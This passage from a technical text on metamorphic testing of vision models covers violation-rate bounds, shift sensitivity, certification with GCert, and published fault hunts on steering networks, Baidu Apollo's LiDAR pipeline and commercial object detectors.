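The share of mutants that lose their label limits what a violation rate can prove. If every mutant keeps the label of its source image, and the classifier gives different answers for an image and its mutant, at least one answer is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same logic to forecasts. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, we can tell before the tournament that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

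### From violations to error rates

Let e0 be the share of source images that a classifier gets wrong, e1 the share of follow-up images it gets wrong, and v the violation rate. If the mutation preserves the label, every pair belongs to one of five groups:

| Source answer | Follow-up answer | Share of pairs | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | r | No |
| Wrong | Right | a | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | b | Yes |
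| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | d | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | s | No |

So e0 = a + d + s, e1 = b + d + s and v = a + b + d. Adding the two error rates gives v + d + 2s, so v can't be larger than their sum. Subtracting them gives b − a, and v can't be smaller than the gap between a and b. Therefore:

|e1 − e0| ≤ v ≤ e0 + e1

The same error rates before and after a mutation (e0 and e1) can give very different violation rates (v). Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 1,000 photographs wrong before a mutation and 100 wrong after it, so that e0 = 4% and e1 = 10%. If all 40 original mistakes remain unchanged, only the 60 new ones produce violations, and v = 6%. If the mutation corrects all 40 and causes 100 errors on other photographs, v = 14%.

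A tester without labels has to infer e0 and e1 from the violation rate. If that rate is 14%, e0 and e1 add up to at least 14%, so at least one of them is 7% or more. If a labelled benchmark has shown that e0 is 4% on these images, e1 must be between 10% and 18%.

Now suppose a share q of the mutants have a different true label from their source images. Each of these can cause a violation without any error by the classifier, so only v − q of the pairs are sure to contain an error. With v = 15% and q = 10%, that is 5%, or 50 of the 150 violations in 1,000 pairs. If q were 15%, the violation rate alone would not show that the classifier had made any errors.

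The 15% violation rate is also too high for a mutation that always preserves the label. With e0 = 4% and e1 = 10%, both measured against each image's own true label, such a mutation can cause at most 14% violations, so at least 1% of the mutants must have changed label.

A mutation that changes the correct label can also hide an error. If a zoom leaves only the cat in the frame and the classifier outputs "dog" both times, the second output is wrong but the test passes.

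Steering networks need a different calculation because their outputs are numbers. If two images share one correct angle and the network's outputs differ by 6°, at least one output is wrong by 3° or more. If any angle within a band 4° wide is safe, the same difference proves only that at least one output lies 1° or more outside the band.

Violation rates also depend heavily on the relation, even when the labels are beyond doubt. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning, yet the score moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions. Swapping White's and Black's positions moved it that much in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Part of this fiftyfold gap comes from the test design, because the rotation test used artificial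 boards of a kind rare in master games and counted the largest score change from seven transformations.

### Errors that stay the same

The pairs in group s never show up as violations. *GenMorph* (2023), which describes a tool for generating metamorphic relations automatically, calls such cases false negatives because the program is wrong and the oracle passes it. In the example with v = 6%, all 40 of the classifier's original mistakes are in this group.

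A classifier might call a husky a wolf because the dog is standing on snow. It will probably still output "wolf" if the tester brightens the photograph or tilts it by 5°. If the tester replaces the snow with a lawn, the output may change to "husky", which reveals the error. A mutation can reveal an error only if it disturbs what the error depends on. Each family disturbs different things, which is the basic reason to expect them to find different faults.

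Using several families should shrink the blind spot but may not remove it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that labelled tests detected more faults overall, but metamorphic tests detected some that the labelled data had missed, so the two methods complement each other, at least for text.

Consistent networks tend to be accurate. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compared 150 image classifiers and found a correlation above 0.8 between their accuracy and the stability of their predictions when colour was removed from the images, with a similar result for rotation. Violation rates are therefore useful for ranking networks when labels are missing, but the correlation alone isn't enough to convert a violation rate into an error rate.

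### Shifts and downsampling

Shifting a photograph by one pixel should be one of the most harmless mutations. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so when the image shifts, the filter responses should shift with it. The DeepWalk paper by Yuan and colleagues suggests that this property makes geometric mutations weak tests.

The argument leaves out downsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only some of the responses, for example every second one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, illustrate the problem using a filter that responds only when a feature is exactly centred. Suppose its responses along one row are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, and the network keeps positions 0, 2 and 4, which include the 4. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the 4 lands on position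 3 and the network discards it.

Blurring the responses before downsampling helps. If the 4 spreads into 1, 2, 1, the kept values add up to 2 both before the shift (the central 2) and after it (1 + 1). But the blur also removes detail, and real networks apply further nonlinear steps that can bring the problem back. InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss tested, has a combined downsampling factor of 60, so we can expect exact stability for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts.

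Their headline result is that a one-pixel change altered the top answer for up to 30% of images, but this figure comes from tests in which they shrank each photograph and placed it inside a larger frame, which is an unusual input. When they instead moved the crop diagonally by one pixel, the top answer changed for between 5% and 14% of images, depending on the network. Even 5% is a lot for a change that nobody can see, particularly as they used a fixed shift and did not search for a harmful one.

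Training on randomly shifted crops doesn't fully solve this. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to be stable only for images similar to those in the training set, where photographers have framed their subjects in typical ways.

Vision transformers have a related problem. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combine information across all the patches through a mechanism called attention. Cutting out patches of this size is mathematically a convolution that keeps one position in 16 along each axis, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also attach a fixed position code to each patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) states that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks.

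Training matters as well as architecture, though. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) moved a crop by one pixel within a larger photograph, which imitates a tiny turn of the camera. It measured whether the label changed, and whether the network's internal description of the image changed enough to match a different picture from a set of 1,300 in the same class. The table gives the percentage of images affected.

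| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Match, random shift | Match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (older convolutional) | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L (newer convolutional) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| open-CLIP (trained on billions of images) | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 (large transformer) | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| AFC (convolutional, built to resist shifts) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |

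DINOv2 is more stable than the old ResNet50 and roughly level with ConvNeXt-L, so a transformer isn't always more fragile than a convolutional network. A plain vision transformer did worse than ResNet50, and its match changed for 63% of images under the worst shift. The shift argument therefore still holds for DINOv2, but we should expect few changed labels from that model. A tester who compares internal descriptions instead of labels would find many more violations, and these may matter if another program takes the descriptions as input.

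Redesigning a transformer can remove most of its sensitivity to image shifts. Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, to prevent downsampling errors. Random whole-pixel shifts changed the answer for 8.6% of images in the original small version and 0.5% in the modified one, with almost the same accuracy. These shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other, but the modified network also did better on realistic shifts. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

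Shifman and Weiss offer a less demanding fix, which selects a crop by a fixed rule before the image reaches the network. One version cut DINOv2's label changes under the worst shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. A developer who optimised only for fewer metamorphic violations would therefore have chosen the less accurate system.

### Contrast, texture and context

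Pixel mutations leave shapes in place and change how clearly they stand out. A unit in a steering network might respond only when a lane marking is at least 40 grey levels brighter than the road. Fog that reduces the difference from 60 to 30 would stop the unit from responding, even though a driver could still see the marking. Rotating the image by 2° would barely change the difference. Pixel mutations should therefore expose networks that depend on a narrow range of contrast or on fine detail.

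Style mutations should expose a dependence on texture. In a 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People saw a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to classify it as an elephant. A network that depends on texture can do very well on ordinary photographs because cats normally have fur. Restyling replaces the usual texture and leaves the outline mostly intact.

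Yuan and colleagues report results that fit this explanation from tests of GCert, their certification framework. They applied mutations from several families to face photographs and tested a ResNet that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Artistic styles and weather filters changed its decisions more readily than geometric mutations did. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to texture bias, but the experiment did not isolate texture, since restyling a face also changes its colours and contrast.

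Another weakness of the comparison is that Yuan and colleagues put the mutations on one scale using the average difference among the pixels that changed. By that measure, a small shift of a face with sharp edges can look severe, while a gentle recolouring can look mild. Their own DeepWalk paper warns against judging mutations by pixel differences, so the ranking of families deserves some caution.

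Texture bias is probably a weaker reason to expect style mutations to cause failures in the largest transformers. In measurements, models such as Google's ViT-22B relied on shape much more than the older convolutional networks did. Style mutations may still cause failures in these large models, but a tester shouldn't assume that texture bias is the cause.

Inserting objects and replacing backgrounds tests whether a detector depends on context. A detector's decision about one object usually draws on an area larger than the object's box. This often helps, because a blurry shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a sofa, but it also lets a new object change the result for something it doesn't touch. In 2018, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos moved a cut-out elephant across a photograph of a living room, and detectors missed or relabelled other objects, some of them far from the elephant. The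 cut-out's unnatural edges may have contributed, so the experiment is stronger evidence that an object can affect distant detections than that the detectors had learned which objects belong in living rooms.

Transformers let distant context affect a patch directly. In standard attention, each patch assigns a score s to every patch and divides a fixed total of attention among them in proportion to eˢ. Suppose two useful patches score 4 and a patch of grass scores 1. Their shares are about 49%, 49% and 2%. If the tester pastes a car over the grass and that patch's score rises to 4, each of the three gets a third. The car has changed the information that reaches a distant patch without covering either useful one. Training may teach a transformer to ignore such changes, but the architecture doesn't prevent them, so there is no structural reason to expect object insertion to stop finding faults.

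These arguments predict tendencies, and the families overlap. Blur is a pixel mutation that also removes texture. Snow made by a generative model may change contrast, texture and context at once, so a failure under snow is weak evidence of which of them the network depended on.

### What GCert can prove

A test with 100 rotated copies of an image says nothing certain about the angles in between. Certification aims to cover them all. For a mutation τ with strength δ, GCert tries to prove that

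f(x) = f(τ(x, δ)) for every ‖δ‖ from 0 to ‖δ‖max

There are infinitely many such images, so GCert uses the latent edits described earlier. In its adjusted generative model G, all strengths of one mutation lie on a straight line from z to z′. GCert joins G to the classifier f and follows this line through the combined network.

This works because many networks are made of units that output max(x, 0). Such units bend a line but leave it straight between the bends. The margin is the score of the original label minus that of its closest rival. Suppose it is 4 at strength 0, falls to 1 at strength 12 and rises to 2 at strength 30, with straight lines in between. The lowest point must be at a bend or an end, so checking three values proves that the margin never reaches zero and the answer never changes.

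If the margin instead falls from 4 to −1 at strength 20 and then rises to 2 at strength 30, the classifier gives a different answer between strengths 16 and 23.3. It keeps its original answer over about 76% of the range, and GCert can calculate bounds on that share too.

Yuan and colleagues call a method sound if it never certifies a network that can change its answer within the range, and complete if it certifies every network that can't. GCert was both sound and complete on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Over 100 test digits, a network with three fully connected layers kept its answer up to an average rotation of 41.1° and an average shift of 6.5 pixels. For a deeper convolutional network, the averages were 72.3° and 9.1 pixels. Adding geometrically altered digits to that network's training raised them to 90.0° and 9.3 pixels. Tolerance to shifts is evidently much easier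 to achieve with plain digits than with ImageNet photographs.

For driving images, they used a faster method that is sound but not complete. It proved that the steering decision held for these shares of 500 images:

| Weather filter | Small | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The remaining 38.3% of images under heavy fog is an upper limit on failures. Some of those images may be safe, but the method's approximations can be too coarse to prove it.

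GCert's results also vary within the semantic family, so "semantic mutation" is too broad a category to predict a failure rate by itself. In another face recognition test with 100 pairs of photographs, the network kept its answer over at least 97.6% of the range of head turns and at least 90.3% of the range of nose sizes. This fell to between 60.3% and 69.7% when the mutation closed or opened the eyes or added glasses.

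These proofs cover only images that G can produce. If G renders fog as a pale wash, a certified network's steering angle might still change in real fog. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert can't certify a change that was absent from G's training data. They also require G to change one property at a time, smoothly. For geometric mutations they checked smoothness at 10,000 sampled points, and all passed, but styles and postures have no comparable ground truth. A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, so a network that labels every digit a 7 would be fully certified.

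### What "provably valid" means

The title of the DeepWalk paper describes its mutations as "provably valid", but Yuan and colleagues prove something weaker than a guarantee for every image. They assume that real images of each class lie on a manifold, a thin region within the space of all possible pixel grids. They define validity, α, as the share of generated images that lie on one of these manifolds, and diversity, β, as the share of the manifolds that the generated images cover.

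Their first result puts a number on the earlier argument against generators with one latent space for all classes. It sets a ceiling on validity:

α ≤ exp(−(D / 2L) · √(2 ln(Kβ)))

K is the number of separate manifolds, D is the smallest distance between any two of them, and L is the limit on how quickly the generator's output can change. At full coverage (β = 1), the ceiling is 12% for ten classes and 2.4% for 1,000 when D / 2L = 1, but 65% and 48% when D / 2L = 0.2. The number of classes has a fairly mild effect, so the claim that such generators fail on real photographs depends mostly on how far apart the classes are compared with L. Yuan and colleagues argue that this distance is large in ImageNet because a car and a dog have little in common.

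DeepWalk treats each class separately, so K equals 1 and the ceiling on validity rises to 100%. Actual validity can still be lower.

Their second result is about discarding bad images. DeepWalk measures how sharply each generated image responds to a small change in its latent position, and drops the most sensitive ones. If it drops a share τ of all images, and invalid images make up a share p of the original total among those dropped, the new validity is

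α′ = (α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)

Suppose 90% of the images are valid and DeepWalk drops 5% of all images, two-fifths of which are invalid, so p = 2%. Validity rises to 91.6%, but 8.4% of the remaining images are still invalid. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if sensitive images are invalid more often than average, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from earlier theoretical and experimental work. In their experiments, DeepWalk dropped less than 1% of its images. Starting from 90%, that could not raise validity above 90.9%, even if every dropped image were invalid.

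Nobody knows the true manifold of dog photographs, so DeepWalk approximates it with a generative model trained on examples. If that model generates five-legged dogs, the calculation may count them as valid. Yuan and colleagues checked the generated images with two automatic scores that compare them with real ones. DeepWalk did better than four older tools on both, but these scores rate a set of images as a whole, so people would have to judge whether each image still matches its label.

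Yuan and colleagues accept that their mutations of driving scenes may bend the road and change the correct steering angle, so they drop the metamorphic relation and instead require three steering networks to agree on each mutated image. If only one angle is correct, disagreement still proves that at least one network is wrong, but the networks will pass if all three have the same fault.

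## Fault hunts in driving models and object detectors

Between 2017 and 2022, several teams ran metamorphic tests on steering networks, a self-driving system and commercial object detectors, and reported thousands of failures. These studies made the method known in computer vision. Most of the systems they tested are now out of date, so the failure counts are only of historical interest, but other researchers still copy the test designs.

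### DeepTest and three steering networks

In 2016 Udacity, an online education company, held a contest to predict a human driver's steering angle from dashboard video. Tian and colleagues used their tool DeepTest on three of the leading entries:

- Rambo came second. It merges three convolutional networks and takes the differences between consecutive frames as input.
- Chauffeur came third. It feeds features from the previous 100 frames into a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next.
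- Epoch came sixth. It is a single convolutional network.

The mutations were the pixel and affine ones described earlier, plus fog and rain added in Photoshop. The relation given earlier allows the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's to be as large as λ times the network's average squared error. It needs some margin because these networks don't match the driver's angle exactly even on unmodified images.

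The margin turns out to be wide. The contest data has a maximum steering angle of 25° either way, and Tian and colleagues divide angles by 25 to get a scale from −1 to 1. If we take their published errors at face value, λ = 5 allows Chauffeur to miss the driver's angle by

√(5 × 0.06) × 25° ≈ 13.7°

The same calculation gives 12.5° for Rambo and 17.7° for Epoch. Epoch, the least accurate network, therefore gets the easiest test, which may be why it had only 393 violations, against 1,092 for Chauffeur and 4,854 for Rambo.

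The choice of λ also decides which mutations look most effective. This table gives the violations across all three networks:

| λ | Seven simple pixel and affine mutations | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

At λ = 1 the simple mutations produce the most violations, but at λ = 5 fog produces 13 times as many as all the simple mutations combined. (The paper's running text swaps the rain and fog figures for λ = 5.) Part of this reversal arises because Tian and colleagues applied the average-error filter described earlier, here with ε = 0.03, to the simple mutations but not to fog or rain. Epoch's average error was 0.18 on foggy images and 0.10 on the originals, so the filter would have excluded fog for that network.

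DeepTest's main total of 6,339 violations, at λ = 5, includes 820 from a search that combines mutations to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. Tian and colleagues checked the violations by hand and agreed that 130, or 2%, were false alarms. The share was 8% for the simple mutations and less than 1% for fog. But they counted a violation as a false alarm when the steering was in fact safe, so these rates don't measure how many of the images a camera could have taken.

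DeepTest also offers indirect evidence that different mutations find different faults. Tian and colleagues made 70,000 images from 1,000 photographs and recorded which neurons each image activated. Different mutations of the same photograph tended to activate different neurons, except in the recurrent part of Chauffeur. However, activating a neuron does not necessarily expose a fault, and two mutations could expose the same weakness through different neurons.

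Retraining Epoch on some of the mutated images cut its average error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10 and in rain from 0.13 to 0.07. Its error on ordinary images also fell, from 0.10 to 0.09. The training images were a random two-thirds of the mutated frames from one recording, and the test images were the rest. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so this is weak evidence that the retrained network would perform well in fog on another road.

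### Learned snow and rain

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's images were unrealistic, since cameras on cars rarely produce sheared or rotated views. DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain was lines drawn over a sharp image, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. When a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

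Their tool, DeepRoad, replaces these filters with a style mutation. It uses a generative network called UNIT, which encodes fine and snowy scenes in a shared latent space, where both versions of a street should have the same code. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a fine-weather frame and decodes it with the snow generator. Training includes the cycle-consistency penalty described earlier. The weather images were 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube. Zhang and colleagues removed frames that showed windscreen wipers.

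The relation compares the network's two outputs directly, so unlike DeepTest's it needs no human steering angles:

|f(x) − f(t(x))| ≤ ε

They ran it with four tolerances, from 10° to 40°, on Chauffeur and two other Udacity networks, Autumn and Rwightman. The table gives violations at the tightest and loosest settings:

| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
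| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

All of Autumn's rain violations exceeded 40°, in a dataset where the largest possible steering change, from full left to full right, is 50°. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn performs poorly because it uses no history from earlier frames, but they also describe it as starting with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved between frames.

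That points to another explanation. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so the snow on a tree can look different from one frame to the next. A person looking at single frames would not notice, but the flicker would appear as movement in the optical flow. Rambo, which had 4,112 of DeepTest's 4,448 fog violations, also works on differences between frames. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, many of the violations were false alarms, because a mutation that is valid for a single photograph may not be valid for video.

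DeepRoad evaluated the generated images by visual comparison with real frames from the YouTube videos and reported no manual check of the violations. The violation counts for Autumn in particular can't be treated as fault counts.

### The same networks in 2025

In 2025, *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, by Liu, Luu and colleagues, tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn again. The networks were outdated by then, but the metamorphic relations were new. Earlier tests mostly compared a clean image with a mutated one, while this paper compares two mutated images, such as light rain with heavy rain, or a red car ahead with a blue one.

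Comparing two mutated images with each other is useful when the mutation inserts an object. A driver may well steer differently when a car appears in front, and it is hard to say by how much. But the car's colour shouldn't matter, so a tester can insert a red car in one copy of the image and a blue car in another, then compare the model's outputs without knowing the correct steering for either. Chauffeur failed this check in 36.0% of cases when the car changed from red to blue, and in 21.6% when it changed from red to white. For Autumn and Rambo, the rate was about 5% or lower.

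The study contains 75 relations and starts from 5,615 Udacity images. For relations under which steering should stay the same, the test reports a violation if half the difference between the two outputs exceeds a threshold, normally 0.02. That threshold corresponds to a difference of only 1° if the outputs use DeepTest's scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over all relations, Chauffeur's violation rate was 37.8% at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. On that scale, the 0.2 threshold would correspond to 10°, the tightest setting in DeepRoad.

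The paper mistakenly assigns the weather and colour relations a formula that would flag steering that changes too little, while its discussion treats large changes as the failures. The results fit the discussion, since violation rates mostly rise as the mutation gets stronger.

One finding shows how much can hang on the top severity level. Liu and colleagues brightened or darkened each image in four steps from a mild starting point and measured the percentage of violations:

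| Step | Chauffeur, brighter | Chauffeur, darker | Rambo, brighter | Rambo, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 8.6 | 58.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the averages that all three networks are more sensitive to darkness than to brightness. This is true of Rambo at every step. For Chauffeur, it depends entirely on step 4, which they describe as completely dark. Nobody can steer from a black image, so a changed output there is not a fault. Without that step, Chauffeur's average is 7.5% for brighter images and 3.2% for darker ones, which reverses the conclusion for that network. They say they inspected the images and found them reasonably realistic, which is hard to reconcile with a completely dark road.

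Scenes that combined an inserted car with bad weather or a gravel road had the highest violation rates for Chauffeur (30.2%) and Rambo (28.1%). Relations that changed only the objects had the lowest rates for all three networks.

### Stray points in a LiDAR scan

Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, runs on real vehicles, whereas the Udacity networks never controlled a commercial car. Liu and colleagues describe how Zhou and Sun tested Apollo's LiDAR perception. Apollo uses a detailed map to mark a region of interest, the roads and junctions where the car could drive. A filter discards laser points outside that region, a convolutional network groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a further step draws a box around each one.

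Zhou and Sun added a few random points outside the region of interest. In the real world these could be airborne dust or sensor noise, so the mutation is roughly the LiDAR counterpart of pixel noise. Since the filter should discard the new points, every obstacle detected before should still be there afterwards. If O is the set of obstacles in the source scan and O′ the set in the follow-up scan, the relation is

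O ⊆ O′

For simplicity they checked only the number of obstacles, |O| ≤ |O′|. This version has no tolerance, so losing a single obstacle is a violation. It can still miss failures, because if a pedestrian disappears and a phantom car appears, the total stays the same and the test passes.

Each of three experiments used 1,000 scans from a Baidu recording. A scan normally held more than 100,000 points. Adding 10 points reduced the number of detected obstacles in 27 scans, adding 100 did so in 121, and adding 1,000 did so in 335. In one scan, 10 extra points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. In another, 1,000 extra points removed three cars.

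Some of these violations may be less serious than they sound, because the count also falls when two neighbouring boxes merge. Running the same scans twice without added points would have shown how much the count varies on its own. Still, the steep rise in violations with the number of added points is hard to explain unless the points are responsible, and Baidu's engineers confirmed the error. They suggested further training on mutated data, which treats the problem as a flaw in what the model learned rather than a coding error.

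Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Accounts of metamorphic testing often mention the two events together, but the test did not find the cause of the crash. Uber ran its own software, which Zhou and Sun could not examine. Although both systems used the same model of LiDAR sensor, the reported fault was in Apollo's processing of the scan, not in the sensor.

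The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. This failure differs from an obstacle vanishing because of stray points. The Apollo test does support the more general worry that perception software in a working driving system could miss a pedestrian whom the sensor had recorded clearly.

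### Pasting objects into photographs

In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su tested eight detectors with a semantic mutation. Four were commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four were public models distributed with Google's TensorFlow. Their tool, MetaOD, pastes an object into an image and checks whether all other detections stay unchanged, as described earlier.

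MetaOD first builds a stock of objects. A segmentation network cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 photographs, and the tool discarded the smallest 90% in each category because small cut-outs tend to be blurred or incomplete. For a photograph that contains birds, for example, the tool then picks the stock bird that most resembles them in a rough pixel comparison and resizes it to their average size.

The position of the pasted object matters most. In a pilot study with 50 photographs, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 when it was pasted at random places. MetaOD therefore starts near an existing object. If the detector fails, MetaOD moves the pasted object towards the centre of the group, and moves it halfway back whenever the failure disappears. The pasted object must never overlap any object that the detector has already found.

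MetaOD checks that the detector still finds the objects it found in the original image, because a bird pasted beside an elephant, for example, hides no part of the elephant. MetaOD ignores the detector's output for the pasted bird, since the cut-out's odd edges might reasonably cause a mistake.

The relation treats the detector's original boxes as correct and scores the new boxes against them using mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that combines how many of the reported boxes are right with how many of the real objects have a box. The new output must score 100%, but a box can shift as long as its intersection over union with the old box stays above a threshold such as 0.5.

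Suppose the detector originally found two cars. If it loses one, the score drops to about 50%. If it keeps both and adds a phantom car, the score drops to 67% when the phantom has the highest confidence, but stays at 100% when it has the lowest. So the test reliably catches lost objects but can overlook phantoms.

MetaOD produced 292,206 images, and 38,345 of them (13.1%) caused failures. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one of the TensorFlow models to 15.6% for Amazon's service. MetaOD deliberately placed objects awkwardly, and about a quarter of the failing images came from moving an object that had already caused a failure, so these rates don't show how often an extra object would cause a failure in ordinary scenes.

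Wang and Su checked only about 800 of the failing images, by sending them to the services again and looking at the results. All the failures they saw involved missing or invented objects, never a wrong label or a badly sized box. They gave no false-alarm rate. To measure how natural the images looked, they compared edge directions in each image with those in the original photograph and found 98% to 99% agreement, against less than 50% for two unrelated photographs. But most of each picture is unchanged, so an image with a bus pasted into the sky could score nearly as well.

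They also retrained a detector on driving photographs, comparing three versions. They first trained all three on the same 900 photographs, then trained each for another 10,000 steps. Continuing with the same photographs gave a mean average precision of 9.3. Adding 900 mutated images that had caused failures raised it to 10.5, while adding 900 mutated images unchecked for failures lowered it to 8.6.

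The comparison suggests that the failures contain information that mutated images in general do not. However, the test set had only 100 photographs, and the labels are suspect. Each mutated image kept the labels of its original photograph, which did not include the pasted object, so a pasted car in the training data counted as background. Wang and Su say overfitting may have caused the drop to 8.6, but the missing labels could also explain it.

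### Changing an image and its labels together

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, avoid the missing-label problem by mutating each image and its labels together. Their method, semSensFuzz, could in principle apply to any sensor, but their experiments used camera images. They started with Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. When the tool pastes a car into a photograph, it also labels the corresponding pixels "car".

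To keep the scene plausible, the tool takes cars and pedestrians from other Cityscapes photographs and pastes them at the same pixel position they had there, which keeps their size and viewing angle roughly right. The two photographs must have their vanishing points in the same quarter of the image. The new object's lower left corner must be on the road, and its brightness must be within about 2% of the brightness of the area it covers. Unlike MetaOD, the tool can paste over existing objects, because the new label map accounts for the parts that become hidden.

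Woodlief and colleagues tested five leading segmentation networks. Write s(image, labels) for the percentage of pixels that a network labels correctly. With x and y as the original image and labels, and x′ and y′ as the mutated pair, they measure

drop = s(x, y) − s(x′, y′)

and count a drop of more than 1 percentage point as a failure. Smaller drops usually come from a few wrong pixels along the edges of objects. For comparison, the bonnet of the camera car fills about 4.3% of each photograph.

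Each of the five networks processed 150,000 mutated images, and together they failed 1,210 times, or in 0.16% of the runs. In one of the worst failures, a pasted car partly hid a truck, and the network labelled part of the truck as a building. EfficientPS and NVIDIA's network had the most failures, 477 and 211, despite having the highest benchmark scores. This goes against the usual link between accuracy and stability, although the five scores were within about two points of each other.

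Three researchers then looked at every failure with a drop of 5 points or more and at a tenth of the smaller ones. If any of them found the image unrealistic, it counted as a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of false alarms:

| Network | Drop of 1–5 points | Drop of 5–10 points | Drop above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11 | 67 | 50 |
| EfficientPS | 43 | 47 | 53 |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38 | 75 | none found |
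| SDCNet | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28 | 67 | none found |

Between 57% and 89% of the small failures were therefore real. For drops of 5 to 10 points, only 25% to 53% of the failures were real in four of the five networks. A badly made image, such as one with a car pasted over a person walking a dog, can cause a large drop as easily as a real weakness can. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers start with the largest drops, but for most of these networks, developers would then see a higher share of false alarms first. They note that rejecting a bad image takes only a few seconds.

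They also tried to automate the check with a classifier trained on about 48,000 original and mutated images. It learned to distinguish originals from mutations but could not separate realistic mutations from unrealistic ones.

A year later, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) applied the approach to LiDAR in *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, mutating recorded scans to make more than 50,000 tests for five LiDAR systems. They describe the false-positive rate as low in their abstract. Inserting a convincing object may be easier in a scan than in an image because there are no colours or reflections to match, but an inserted car must still block the laser points behind it.

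### What replaced these systems

A Udacity network takes images from one camera and returns one number. Production systems typically combine cameras with LiDAR, according to Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), who give Waymo and Baidu Apollo as examples in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that test methods had mostly dealt with one sensor at a time.

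When a vehicle combines sensors, a fault found by testing the camera network alone may not make the whole system fail. If fog makes the camera network lose a pedestrian, the LiDAR may still detect the pedestrian. Combining sensors can also introduce faults that a single-sensor test can't expose, for instance when two sensors give different positions for a cyclist.

Newer fault hunts therefore test larger parts of the system. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents SimsV, a tool that looks for perception failures in Apollo as it runs in a simulator. SimsV adds or removes obstacles, or changes their position, speed and direction. The simulator then generates sensor data from the whole altered scene, so an added car doesn't have the cut-out edges of one pasted into an image, but the test is only as realistic as the simulator.

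In *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) tested a single component, Apollo's camera module, by changing the brightness around obstacles in its input images. If a change at some distance from an obstacle makes the module miss it, extending the change closer to the obstacle should not make the module detect it again. Zhang found detections that broke this relation. Only driving tests can show whether such errors cause a crash.

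### Why the counts cannot rank the families

The violation counts in these studies cannot be added up to rank the mutation families, because the tolerances differ too much. A change of about 1° in steering may be a violation for Liu and colleagues, while DeepRoad allows at least 10° and DeepTest about 14° for Chauffeur. The detector studies also measure violations in lost boxes or percentages of pixels, which cannot be converted to degrees.

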